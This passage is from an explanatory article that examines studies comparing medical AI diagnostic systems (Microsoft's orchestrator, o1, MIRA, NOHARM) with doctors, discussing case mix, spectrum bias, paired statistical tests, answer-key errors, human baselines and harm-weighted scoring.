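| 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 points |

The doctors could consult reference materials for the emergency cases too, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

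The new design therefore addressed two of the main criticisms. Doctors with reference materials scored well above the 19.9% in the preprint, which suggests that banning those materials had lowered scores. But the doctors still trailed the system by a very wide margin on the puzzle cases, so the ban can't have been the main cause of the gap. The emergency cases partly address the objection about selection, since they came from hospital records and not from a journal looking for puzzles. The system's lead was smaller on them, as we would expect if that objection were right, but it was still more than 33 points.

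The comparison again left out the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such complex cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports, citing TechCrunch. Sada El-Balad's *هل اقترب عصر الطبيب الآلي؟* notes that neither side could examine a patient or look at a scan. *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) repeats Futurism's point that the exercise imitated a conversation with a patient only to a limited extent, because an AI agent still retrieved the details from existing records. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and misunderstand questions.

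Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". Much of that result came from the underlying language models. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the puzzle cases with a short prompt, at about $8,400 per case. The panel added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000. On the emergency cases, it did not significantly improve accuracy or cost. It helped weaker models more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

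According to Inc. Russia, the newer GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the puzzle cases with the short prompt and almost 87% with the panel. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% with either. With the short prompt, it did worse than GPT-5 on the puzzle cases. A hospital can't assume that a model's score will hold for the next version, even if that version is better at most things.

### Recalculating the result for a different clinic

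Standardisation can show whether a system that wins on a test would also win in a clinic with a different case mix. The method is to measure accuracy separately for each type of case, then average those accuracies using the proportions found in the clinic of interest:

$$\text{standardised accuracy} = p_1a_1 + p_2a_2 + \dots + p_na_n$$

Here each $a$ is the accuracy on one type of case, and each $p$ is the share of the clinic's patients with that type of case. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates in a country with many old people and one with few.

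Suppose that doctors correctly diagnose 95% of routine cases and 40% of hard ones, while a system correctly diagnoses 90% of routine cases and 80% of hard ones. (These figures are invented.) If a researcher tests both on 100 routine cases and 100 hard ones, the doctors get 135 of the 200 right (67.5%) and the system gets 170 right (85%). A newspaper could accurately report that the system made fewer than half as many errors as the doctors (30 compared with 65).

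Now suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients, of whom only 5% are hard cases. The doctors correctly diagnose 9,025 of the 9,500 routine cases and 200 of the 500 hard ones, or 92.25% overall. The system correctly diagnoses 8,550 of the routine cases and 400 of the hard ones, or 89.5% overall. If the clinic replaced its doctors with the system because of the test, it would misdiagnose 1,050 patients instead of 775.

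| Share of hard cases | Doctors correct | System correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 67.5% | 85% |
| 11.1% (break-even point) | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 5% (the clinic) | 92.25% | 89.5% |

The system and the doctors perform equally well on average when one case in nine is hard, because the system's 40-point advantage on that case cancels the doctors' 5-point advantage on each of the eight routine ones. A clinic with a higher share of hard cases should prefer the system.

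This reversal is possible only because each side is better at one type of case. The system's overall lead is the average of its leads on each type, weighted by how common that type is, so if it were ahead on both routine and hard cases, it would be ahead on any mix of the two.

Microsoft's published figures fit that description, since the system leads by 47.1 points on the puzzle cases and 33.5 on the emergency cases. If 5% of a hospital's patients resembled the puzzle cases and the rest resembled the emergency cases, the system would get 80.4% right and the doctors 46.3%. With any mixture of the two, the system's lead would stay between 33.5 and 47.1 points. Case mix could therefore account for the lead only if hospitals also treat patients unlike those in either set.

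Many such patients visit general practices, with coughs, sore backs and rashes. Suppose that 90% of a clinic's patients are of this kind and the other 10% resemble the emergency cases. The doctors would then be more accurate overall if they beat the system by more than 3.7 percentage points on the ordinary patients. For example, if the doctors diagnosed 94% of the ordinary patients correctly and the system 90%, the doctors would be right for 89.3% of all patients and the system for 89.0%.

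Neither version of the study provides evidence of a four-point gap in doctors' favor on ordinary complaints. The system could just as well be better than doctors at diagnosing coughs and rashes, and it would then outperform them in every clinic. Its supporters can fairly say that it is ahead in both groups anyone has measured, and that critics have no figures for the third group, on which their argument depends. But most patients are in that third group, and a company that wants to sell the system for general use should be the one to test it on them.

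The calculation also treats each set as a single type of case. The 33.5-point lead is an average, and the doctors may have diagnosed some kinds of emergency patient more accurately than the system did. At a hospital with many such patients, the system's lead would be smaller than calculated.

### Why 47% isn't doctors' accuracy at work

The doctors' score of 47% in this test can't be taken as their accuracy with emergency patients in daily work, because of where the correct answers came from. If it were, more than half of the people they admitted would have the wrong diagnosis, which is several times the rate that chart reviews find among hospital inpatients.

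The records come from a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019, described in *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). The answer key for each case started from the diagnosis in the patient's hospital record, which doctors had reached while caring for the patient. Those doctors would score close to 100% against this key, because they supplied the answers. That score would be no more meaningful as a measure of their accuracy than the 47% is. The two figures do suggest that a real hospital can often reach a diagnosis that a generalist working alone misses in a typed exercise.

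The hospital's doctors had a much better chance of reaching the right diagnosis than the doctors in the test. They could examine the patient, look at the scans, ask colleagues and watch how the illness developed after admission. The doctors in the test had only typed replies from a gatekeeper, which had invented some of them. The 47% measures how often generalists working under those restrictions reached the hospital's eventual diagnosis.

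Since the system faced the same restrictions, the gap between 80% and 47% is a real difference in performance on this exercise. But the restrictions probably hurt the doctors more. Language models are best at reading and writing text, while the doctors had to work without seeing or touching a patient or consulting colleagues.

The answer key also contains mistakes. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). That is roughly the share of emergency cases that the system got wrong. If the unreviewed cases contain similar mistakes, the judge will have marked some correct diagnoses as errors, for both the system and the doctors.

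### Spectrum bias

Standardisation works only if the accuracy measured for each type of patient still holds in the new clinic. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein explained why it often doesn't. They asked why so many promising medical tests had proved worthless in practice, and found that one reason was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range, or spectrum, of patients. The resulting distortion is now called spectrum bias.

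One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that many bowel cancers release. The test looked excellent when researchers compared patients who had advanced cancer with people who had no bowel disease. It did much worse at the tasks doctors needed it for, finding early cancers and telling cancer apart from other bowel diseases.

A narrow spectrum of patients can distort both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that a test detects 95% of advanced cancers but only 60% of early ones. Its sensitivity will be 91.5% in a study where 90% of the cancers are advanced, but 67% in a screening programme where 20% are. Specificity will also be lower in a clinic than in the study if the study's healthy group consists of medical students, while the clinic's patients without cancer have ulcers and inflamed bowels.

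Ransohoff and Feinstein showed that a test's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value can all change with the mix of patients. The simplest textbook account treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, so that only the positive predictive value changes with the base rate. Standardisation can correct for a different mix of patients if the researchers recorded how advanced each cancer was and tested enough early ones. It can't correct for types of patient missing from the study, because there is no accuracy figure for them.

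The puzzle cases are a narrow spectrum in this sense, since every patient has something worth publishing. The emergency cases are broader, but Libnanews reports that they include only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. They exclude patients who went straight to intensive care and everyone the emergency department sent home, such as a man whose chest pain turned out to be a pulled muscle.

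Every case in SDBench has a real disease behind it, so a player loses nothing by assuming that there is something to find. A doctor who made the same assumption in general practice would send many healthy people for biopsies. Where a disease is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections, as they did in the screening programme described earlier. SDBench can measure the system's correct detections but not its false alarms in healthy patients, because it includes none. The running bill is only a partial substitute, because it penalises unnecessary tests on ill people but not false diagnoses in healthy ones.

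Spectrum bias affects doctors' scores too. Generalists sensibly think of common illnesses first, because most of the people they see have nothing serious. On a set of rare diseases, the same habit looks like incompetence. The doctors' 36% and the system's 83% on the puzzle cases are therefore weak evidence of how well either would perform in those doctors' own clinics.

Ransohoff and Feinstein were also concerned that the test result and the true diagnosis be determined independently, each by someone who does not know the other. SDBench departs from this whenever its gatekeeper, which has access to the correct diagnosis, makes up a biopsy report.

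Microsoft plans to study the system at Beth Israel Deaconess with patients who agree to take part. Inc. Russia reports that these patients will receive their normal care while the system makes its own recommendations, which the researchers will compare with the doctors' decisions. Lapid adds that the study will test how well the system can triage people in emergency waiting rooms, or decide how urgently each person needs care. Many of these people will go home the same day, so the researchers could count false alarms for the first time. To count missed diagnoses as well, they would need to follow up with the people who went home, since some patients sent home from an emergency department turn out to be seriously ill.

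## Two emergency-department studies: which doctors, and which answer key

Microsoft's emergency cases came from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two other comparisons used patients from the same hospital, and the AI system scored higher than the doctors in both. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose language model the notes on 76 emergency patients. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built MIRA, an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as ordering tests), and ran it through several hundred past cases.

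Both results depend on which doctors took part and who determined the correct diagnosis. *Nature* published the referees' reports on MIRA with the authors' replies, which show how much of a result can change when someone questions those choices.

### The same 76 patients at three moments

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024. They randomly chose patients admitted from a hospital's emergency department and used each patient's record as it stood at three moments: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after an emergency doctor's assessment, and on arrival at a ward or intensive care. Two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) who specialised in internal medicine read the same text as o1. At each stage, the model and the doctors listed up to five possible diagnoses.

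Two other physicians scored every list from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 means that the list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it. The article reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of patients:

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
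| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

A list counts as correct even if the right diagnosis is in fifth place, so making a list is easier than naming one disease. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 published puzzle cases but put it first in only 52%. A list is still useful in an emergency because a doctor can use it to decide what to rule out.

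The scorers were not supposed to know which lists came from the model. Doctors and language models write differently, so the researchers used software to extract the names of the diseases, spell out abbreviations and put every list in the same format. They also asked the scorers to guess where each list came from. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, and Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful. But when the first scorer did guess, they were nearly always right, with correct guesses for 15.2% of the lists and wrong ones for only about 1%. This probably can't explain all of o1's lead at triage, but it shows that the blinding was incomplete.

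The two scorers gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Some disagreements would have been between a 4 and a 5, which makes no difference to the table, but in other cases the discussion must have determined whether a list counted as correct.

### Why the same patients call for a paired test

At triage, o1 was correct for nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. When calculated separately, their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 56% to 77% for o1 and 44% to 66% for the doctor), so the result may look inconclusive.

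Comparing those intervals is the wrong test here. They allow for the possibility that one side happened to get easier patients, but o1 and the doctors had the same patients. The informative patients are those on whom the two sides differ. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, ignores everyone whom both sides got right or both got wrong. It uses only two counts: *b*, the patients whom only the system got right, and *c*, the patients whom only the doctor got right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these patients is like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* should be about equal. For reasonably large counts, the test statistic is:

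$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

We know from the totals of 51 and 42 that *b* − *c* is nine, but not how large *b* and *c* are. If o1 was right on every patient the doctor got right, plus nine more, then *b* is 9 and *c* is 0. A split that lopsided would have a probability of 0.4% if the two were equally accurate. If their correct answers overlapped as little as the totals allow, *b* is 34 and *c* is 25, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The same two percentages could therefore be strong evidence of a difference in accuracy or hardly any.

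As in the opening example, the average gain doesn't show how many patients would lose a correct answer if a hospital replaced this doctor's list with o1's. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 25.

Brodeur and colleagues analysed the emergency cases with a regression model that allows for some patients being harder than others for everyone. They found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. The earlier leads are therefore unlikely to be due to which patients happened to be sampled.

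o1's leads could still be due to luck in which doctors the study recruited. At the second stage, one doctor was right about seven more patients than the other, and o1 was right about eight more than the better doctor. If we assume that the accuracy of individual attending physicians has a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the average of two randomly chosen physicians would typically be about six points from the true average, while the average of 20 would be less than two points from it. Testing the same two doctors on more patients can't remove this uncertainty.

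### What the notes and the answer key contained

An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), describes the notes in more detail. By the second stage, they included the emergency doctor's explanation of their decisions, and by the third, the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. The model and the two physicians could therefore read other doctors' diagnoses. Their scores at these stages partly measure how well they used those diagnoses, which may be why everyone improved. Triage is the fairest test of independent diagnosis, although even the nurse's notes included a presumptive diagnosis.

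To make the answer key, two physicians separately read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and then agreed on a final diagnosis. Using later visits is a strength, because an illness often becomes clearer with time. But the same two physicians, who were also authors of the paper, then scored the lists. Blinding limits favouritism towards the model, but it can't correct a mistake they made when reading the record, because they would score the lists against the same mistaken diagnosis.

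The 2024 version claimed "superhuman performance in every experiment", but some of its results didn't support that. On the six written cases from Goh's trial, o1-preview scored 20.2 percentage points higher than doctors with normal resources, but the confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9. On a set of teaching cases, it wasn't significantly better than attending physicians or trainees at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The version in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman" and acknowledged that making an exact diagnosis is often not an emergency doctor's most pressing task.

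### An agent in a copy of the hospital's software

MIRA does more of a doctor's work than o1 did. It runs on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, inside a simulated hospital record system. It begins by questioning a "patient", played by another language model that knows only the history in the real patient's record. It can then order examinations, blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs, request operations, and admit the patient with a diagnosis.

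If MIRA orders a test that the real patient never had, the system returns "N/A". Ferber and colleagues thought this was safer than making up a result, which is what Microsoft's gatekeeper does. Some of their patients took more than 20 drugs, and a made-up blood result that didn't reflect the effects of one of them could mislead every later decision.

The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of Beth Israel Deaconess records. Each patient had one of eight conditions, from appendicitis (148 patients) to pancreatic cancer (23). Doctors worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same tests, using an ordinary screen. According to a table published with the *Nature Medicine* comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), MIRA diagnosed 273 of the 311 patients correctly (87.8%) and the doctors diagnosed 243 correctly (78.1%).

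With this many patients, the overlap between MIRA's and the doctors' correct answers matters little. Even with the smallest possible overlap, MIRA alone would be right on 68 patients and the doctors alone on 38, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Ferber and colleagues had tested enough patients to rule out a lucky selection, but the referees objected to almost everything else about the study.

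### The doctors MIRA competed against

In the first draft, the comparison group was four residents (doctors still in specialist training) and two subspecialists. According to the *Peer Review File, Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the referees said this group could not support a claim about "human physicians". One referee asked for board-certified emergency physicians.

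Ferber and colleagues replied that Germany, where they work, has no board certification in emergency medicine, and that residents two to four years into their training provide most of its emergency care. They nevertheless repeated the comparison with four board-certified doctors who had 7 to 11 years' experience and had also worked in emergency departments. The new group diagnosed more accurately than the first six, but MIRA still did better on most measures. The authors made the new group the main comparison, moved the first group's results to the supplement, and toned down their claims.

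This was a substantial improvement, and MIRA kept its lead, but the change didn't fully meet the referee's request. The *Nature Medicine* table lists the ten doctors as specialists in internal medicine, radiology, and blood diseases and cancer. Of the 311 cases, 133 were appendicitis, diverticulitis or inflammation of the gallbladder, which often require a surgeon's opinion.

The conditions of the test may have mattered as much as the doctors' qualifications. Another referee argued that the task suited an AI agent better than a person. The authors answered that both sides had identical tools, and that MIRA was limited to 20 turns while the doctors had no limit. But identical tools can be harder for a person to use than for a program. For example, a doctor who wanted 30 blood tests had the tedious job of picking each one from a list of about 250, without the ready-made panels that hospital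 software normally offers.

MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, compared with 34.6% for the first group of doctors and 28.3% for the second. One referee wrote that an agent which gains accuracy merely by ordering more tests "is not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive."

The authors replied that MIRA typically ordered about seven more blood measurements per patient than the board-certified group, that these cost little, and that MIRA did not order more scans than the doctors. They added a discussion of how a second agent could veto wasteful tests, but did not measure how much of MIRA's lead came from the extra results. The board-certified doctors ordered fewer blood tests than the first group and still diagnosed more accurately, so the number of tests can't be the whole explanation.

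### Which patients remained, and who checked the answers

One referee objected that the authors had deliberately removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses, who are common in real emergency departments. Ferber and colleagues replied that they had removed only 26 of the 600 cases they reviewed by hand, and only because the database lacked essential evidence. For instance, some pneumonia patients had arrived with a chest X-ray from another hospital. The authors added a flow chart of the selection and a fuller explanation to the paper.

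That is a good answer about the 26 patients, but an earlier step probably made the cases easier. The researchers had used both the emergency department's diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis to exclude anyone admitted under a completely different diagnosis. This was sensible because the evidence for such a patient's real illness might not have existed on the first day. But the rule also removed patients whom the emergency doctors had initially misdiagnosed, the people a second opinion could help most.

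The remaining cases were ones the hospital's own doctors had broadly right from the start. This selection probably raised the scores of both MIRA and the doctors, and nobody knows which it helped more. Neither 87.8% nor 78.1% is a good estimate of accuracy in an emergency department.

All of the patients had also needed admission. In response to the referees, the authors created 80 further cases of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, including some patients a doctor could safely send home. MIRA admitted every patient who needed it. This is encouraging, but doctors wrote or adapted these cases for the test, and there are recognised scoring systems for deciding whether people with these two conditions need admission.

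Another objection was that the answer key could penalise a reasonable judgement made on the first day. The key was the diagnosis at discharge, which the hospital may have reached using results that arrived days later. A referee suggested that a panel of emergency physicians diagnose some of the patients from the initial information alone. The authors instead had one experienced physician do this for 90 patients, and the physician agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time.

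Their reply doesn't state whether this physician already knew the recorded diagnosis, which would make agreement much easier. The physician received all the initial information and was right in 90 cases out of 90, while doctors who had to obtain it through the simulation were right 78% of the time. If the physician didn't know the diagnosis, this gap suggests that many of the other doctors' errors came from failing to ask a question or order a test, and fewer from misinterpreting what they found. Gathering information is a medical skill, but it is also the one that an unfamiliar screen and a simulated patient are most likely to distort.

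The check also gave a different result from Microsoft's emergency cases, where clinicians corrected nearly a fifth of the diagnoses they reviewed. Ferber and colleagues' stricter selection may explain much of the difference.

A faulty answer key can create a false lead only if one side is more likely to share its mistakes. Suppose a system is really right 90% of the time and doctors 80%, and a random tenth of the key is wrong in ways that neither side matches. Their scores fall to 81% and 72%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to nine. A model could share the key's mistakes if it had seen the key. MIMIC-IV is available to registered researchers, and the authors added a warning, at a referee's request, that GPT-4o might have encountered it in training. They think this is unlikely.

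### A 90-point gap from a scoring rule

The largest difference in MIRA's first draft was in the drugs patients already took at home. MIRA correctly prescribed 94.6% of them for the hospital stay, while the doctors correctly prescribed 5.1%.

MIRA was instructed to list every drug. Many doctors wrote "continue home meds", which is normal in an emergency department, but the scoring rule counted this as no match. The result is therefore not evidence that doctors forget 95% of their patients' medication. A referee wrote that the gap between MIRA and the doctors measured "compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence."

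Ferber and colleagues replied that they had asked the doctors to prescribe each drug, but they agreed that the shorthand was common practice and gave it full credit. Under the new rule, the board-certified doctors matched the hospital's record in 88.5% of decisions. If MIRA's score stayed at about 94.6%, the gap shrank from almost 90 points to about six, although the doctors' original score of 5.1% came from the first group.

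The referee then asked what the remaining 11.5% meant, since two competent doctors can manage the same patient differently. The authors concluded that the comparison measured how completely people had filled in a form. They moved it to the supplement and said it was not evidence of better clinical performance.

This error was easy to notice because the result was absurd. If a scoring rule had wrongly taken ten points from the doctors, the result would have looked like an ordinary win for the AI system. The score for operations and other procedures had a less obvious fault. It rewarded correct requests but did not penalise unnecessary ones. After the researchers added a penalty, MIRA was still closer to the hospital's record than either group of doctors.

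Ferber and colleagues were also right to avoid a single answer key for treatment. In their supplement, they point out that a hospital's record shows only one of several valid ways to reach a diagnosis, and that some of the blood tests it lists were part of a routine panel. They therefore judged new prescriptions against current guidelines instead of what the hospital had prescribed, sometimes more than a decade earlier.

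The developers' institution, EKFZ for Digital Health, described MIRA's treatment decisions as safe in its announcement, *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*. The evidence was at first one physician's review of 468 drug orders for 56 patients, a sample that a referee thought too small for an autonomous agent. The authors then checked the newly started drugs of all 311 patients and found no severe errors, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

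### Eight wins for AI, and an older verdict

The *Nature Medicine* table includes both of these studies among eight comparisons of physicians and AI systems, and in all eight the AI system working alone had the higher score. Two are the trials of doctors using GPT-4. The other four tested Google's models, each against about 20 doctors:

| Test | Doctors | What counted | Doctors' score | AI's score |
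|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 journal puzzle cases | 20 internists | Correct diagnosis among ten | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| 159 text consultations with actors | 20 primary care doctors | Correct first diagnosis | 66% | 78% |
| Text consultations with images and documents | 19 primary care doctors | Correct diagnosis among three | 68% | 80% |
| 100 illnesses over several visits | 21 primary care doctors | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

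Eight results in the same direction would be hard to explain by chance or by a fault in one study, but some faults recur across studies. Nearly all the doctors were generalists, and in the three tests with actors they had to consult by typing, which few doctors do at work. The scoring also varies too much for the results to be averaged. In the 159 consultations, for example, counting the top three diagnoses instead of only the first raised the AI's score from 78% to 90%, a gain equal to the 12 points by which it had led the doctors.

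Takita and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians*, combined 83 studies, mostly of models that newer ones have since replaced. They found no significant difference between the models and non-expert physicians, but the models did significantly worse than experts. A study could therefore report that the same model matched doctors or did worse than them, depending on which doctors it recruited.

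The eight newer results suggest that models have since moved ahead of generalists on this kind of test. Too few experts took part to show whether models have overtaken experts too. They might have, because the models' lead over generalists could now be larger than the experts' lead over generalists.

### What a sound human baseline requires

Researchers outside medicine have had the same problem. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined claims that AI systems had overtaken people on well-known tests of language understanding. They found that the people had sometimes answered only a small part of the test the systems took, that the answer keys contained errors, and that researchers often gave few details about who the people were or how much they were paid. Pay matters because people who earn little per answer have a reason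 to hurry.

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and provides a checklist for future ones. Under the checklist, researchers should state which population the baseline represents and recruit enough suitable people from it. They should give people and models the same questions under comparable conditions, and report the instructions, time, tools and training that people had. They should report the uncertainty in both scores and test the difference statistically.

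By these standards, Brodeur and colleagues did well on the questions, since everyone read the same notes, but poorly on recruitment, since two internists can't represent physicians in general. Ferber and colleagues recruited more doctors, but only one doctor in each group handled each case. Four doctors shared 311 cases, about 78 each, so one weak or hurried doctor could noticeably lower the group's score.

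A baseline also has to specify whether it represents one doctor or several. If three doctors, each right 78.1% of the time, diagnosed the same patient and made their errors independently, a majority of them would be right 87.7% of the time:

$$0.781^3 + 3 \times 0.781^2 \times 0.219 \approx 0.877$$

That is almost exactly MIRA's score. Real doctors tend to find the same cases difficult, so a real panel would probably gain less. Ferber and colleagues objected that emergency departments don't have several doctors separately diagnose each patient, and they are right. MIRA's result is evidence that it can outperform one doctor working alone, which is how many patients are seen, but not that it can outperform a hospital team.

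The authors' defence of using residents as the baseline therefore deserves more credit than the referees gave it. A hospital that has only a resident on duty at night should want to know whether MIRA makes fewer errors than that resident, and a comparison with senior emergency physicians wouldn't show this. The hospital would need that comparison if it were considering whether MIRA could replace the senior colleague whom the resident phones for advice.

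## Written specialist advice: counting errors by the harm they could do

Most of the tests described so far count every wrong diagnosis as one error, whether it delays treatment for a rash by a week or sends someone with a heart attack home. If two systems each make 10 errors in 100 cases, but one mostly confuses rashes and the other mostly misses heart attacks, the second is much more dangerous.

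To compare them, we need the expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by its severity and added up over all the kinds:

$$\text{expected harm} = p_1s_1 + p_2s_2 + \dots + p_ns_n$$

Suppose the system in the opening example makes 3 serious errors and 7 minor ones per 100 patients, while doctors make 1 serious error and 14 minor ones. If a serious error is 20 times as bad as a minor one, the system does 67 units of harm (7 + 3 × 20) and the doctors do 34 (14 + 20). The system makes a third fewer errors but does about twice the harm. The doctors do less harm whenever a serious error is more than 3.5 times as bad as a minor one, so people can agree that the doctors are safer without agreeing on the number 20.

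In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had two language models write senior doctors' first ward-round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital, using colleagues' earlier notes. Three emergency physicians scored these and the hospital's own records without knowing who had written them. The records by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, averaged 24.14 points out of 25, against 23.86 for the doctors', mainly because DeepSeek scored higher for listing alternative diagnoses and predicting how patients would fare. But DeepSeek's records had nearly twice as many errors (2.56 each, against 1.38), and eight of them could have caused permanent harm or worse, compared with two of the doctors'.

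However, the study's statistics are unreliable. It reports that the number of high-harm records differed significantly between the doctors and the two models, but counts of two, five and eight would differ that much by chance about 16% of the time, not the stated 2%. It also reports no significant difference in average harm, although its averages and spreads imply a clear one. Either the tests or the figures must contain a mistake.

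### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

When a doctor has to decide only whether to treat or test for one disease, the possible errors are missed cases and false alarms. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed weighing them against each other with a quantity called net benefit. Their method starts from how likely the disease would have to be before the patient wanted something done about it.

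*Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a follow-up paper, gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. At exactly 20% he is undecided, so a 20% chance of missing a cancer must matter as much to him as an 80% chance of an unnecessary biopsy. This means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% would mean he considered it 19 times as bad.

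If $p_t$ is the threshold and $n$ the number of patients, then:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

The last fraction converts false alarms into the same units as detected cancers. At a threshold of 20%, it equals a quarter, so four unnecessary biopsies cancel out one detected cancer.

The table compares two invented systems on 1,000 men, of whom 100 have cancer, with the net benefit given per 1,000 men.

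| Policy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Total errors | Net benefit at 20% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 90 | 180 | 190 | 45 | 81 |
| Selective system | 60 | 45 | 85 | 49 | 58 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 900 | 900 | −125 | 53 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The selective system makes fewer than half as many errors as the cautious one, but it is the better choice only for men who think a missed cancer is less than 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For a man with a 5% threshold, the cautious system is better, even though it makes more errors than a policy of never doing a biopsy. The last two rows matter because a system is worth having only if it beats both treating everyone and treating no one, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* notes.

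*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who subtracted the losses due to false alarms from the profits of correct predictions. The paper observes that in medicine people usually can't measure either. Net benefit doesn't measure how bad a missed cancer is, but it lets people who disagree about the threshold each put in their own and see whether their choice of system changes.

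### How NOHARM scores a piece of advice

When a family doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, the reply may cover a dozen tests, drugs and follow-up visits, each of which could cause harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this kind of advice, called Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine (NOHARM). The team has since revised it, most recently in 2026.

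The study uses 100 real questions that physicians at an academic medical centre sent to specialists in ten fields. Unlike journal cases, these questions include irrelevant details and leave out useful ones, although the researchers added information where a case would otherwise have been unclear. Physicians selected small changes to each case, which produced 1,000 variants.

The researchers then needed a list of things a doctor might plausibly do in each case. Language models generated 17,278 options, and merging the duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how much harm a wrong decision could do:

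| Rating | What a good adviser does | Potential harm from doing otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Recommends the action | Severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) |
| 6, 5 or 4 | Either | None counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Doesn't recommend the action | Mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) |

Leaving out an action in the top row is an error of omission, such as not suggesting a standard antibiotic for a simple urinary infection. Recommending an action in the bottom row is an error of commission, such as prescribing opioids for the pain of that infection. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise, it drops to a lower level.

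The main score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended, and precision is the share of its rated recommendations that were appropriate. They resemble sensitivity and positive predictive value, but apply to pieces of advice instead of patients. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

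Wu and colleagues first multiply each action by a weight of 1 if the potential harm is mild, 8 if moderate and 24 if severe. A system that makes any severe error scores zero for that case.

Suppose a case has one essential action (weight 24), one moderately important one (8) and two minor ones (1 each). System A recommends everything except the moderately important action and adds a mildly harmful one. System B leaves out only the essential action and recommends nothing harmful. If all actions counted equally, B would score 86% and A 75%. With the weights, A scores 85% and B scores 45%, but B's score is then set to zero because its omission was severe.

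The researchers weighted a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one because the ranking of the systems hardly changed when they tried nearby values, not because anyone had measured that ratio. Ranking the systems only by how often they make severe errors also gives almost the same order, so the choice of weights matters little for deciding which system is best. But the weights greatly affect the size of the scores, so the rate of severe errors is easier to interpret than F1.

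A less obvious weakness is that the scale uses one number for both the rater's certainty and the harm an error could do. A rater may be certain that a patient should receive a leaflet and that forgetting it would do little harm. The rater would then have to either exaggerate the harm by giving a 9 or understate their certainty by giving a 7.

### How often the advice could do severe harm

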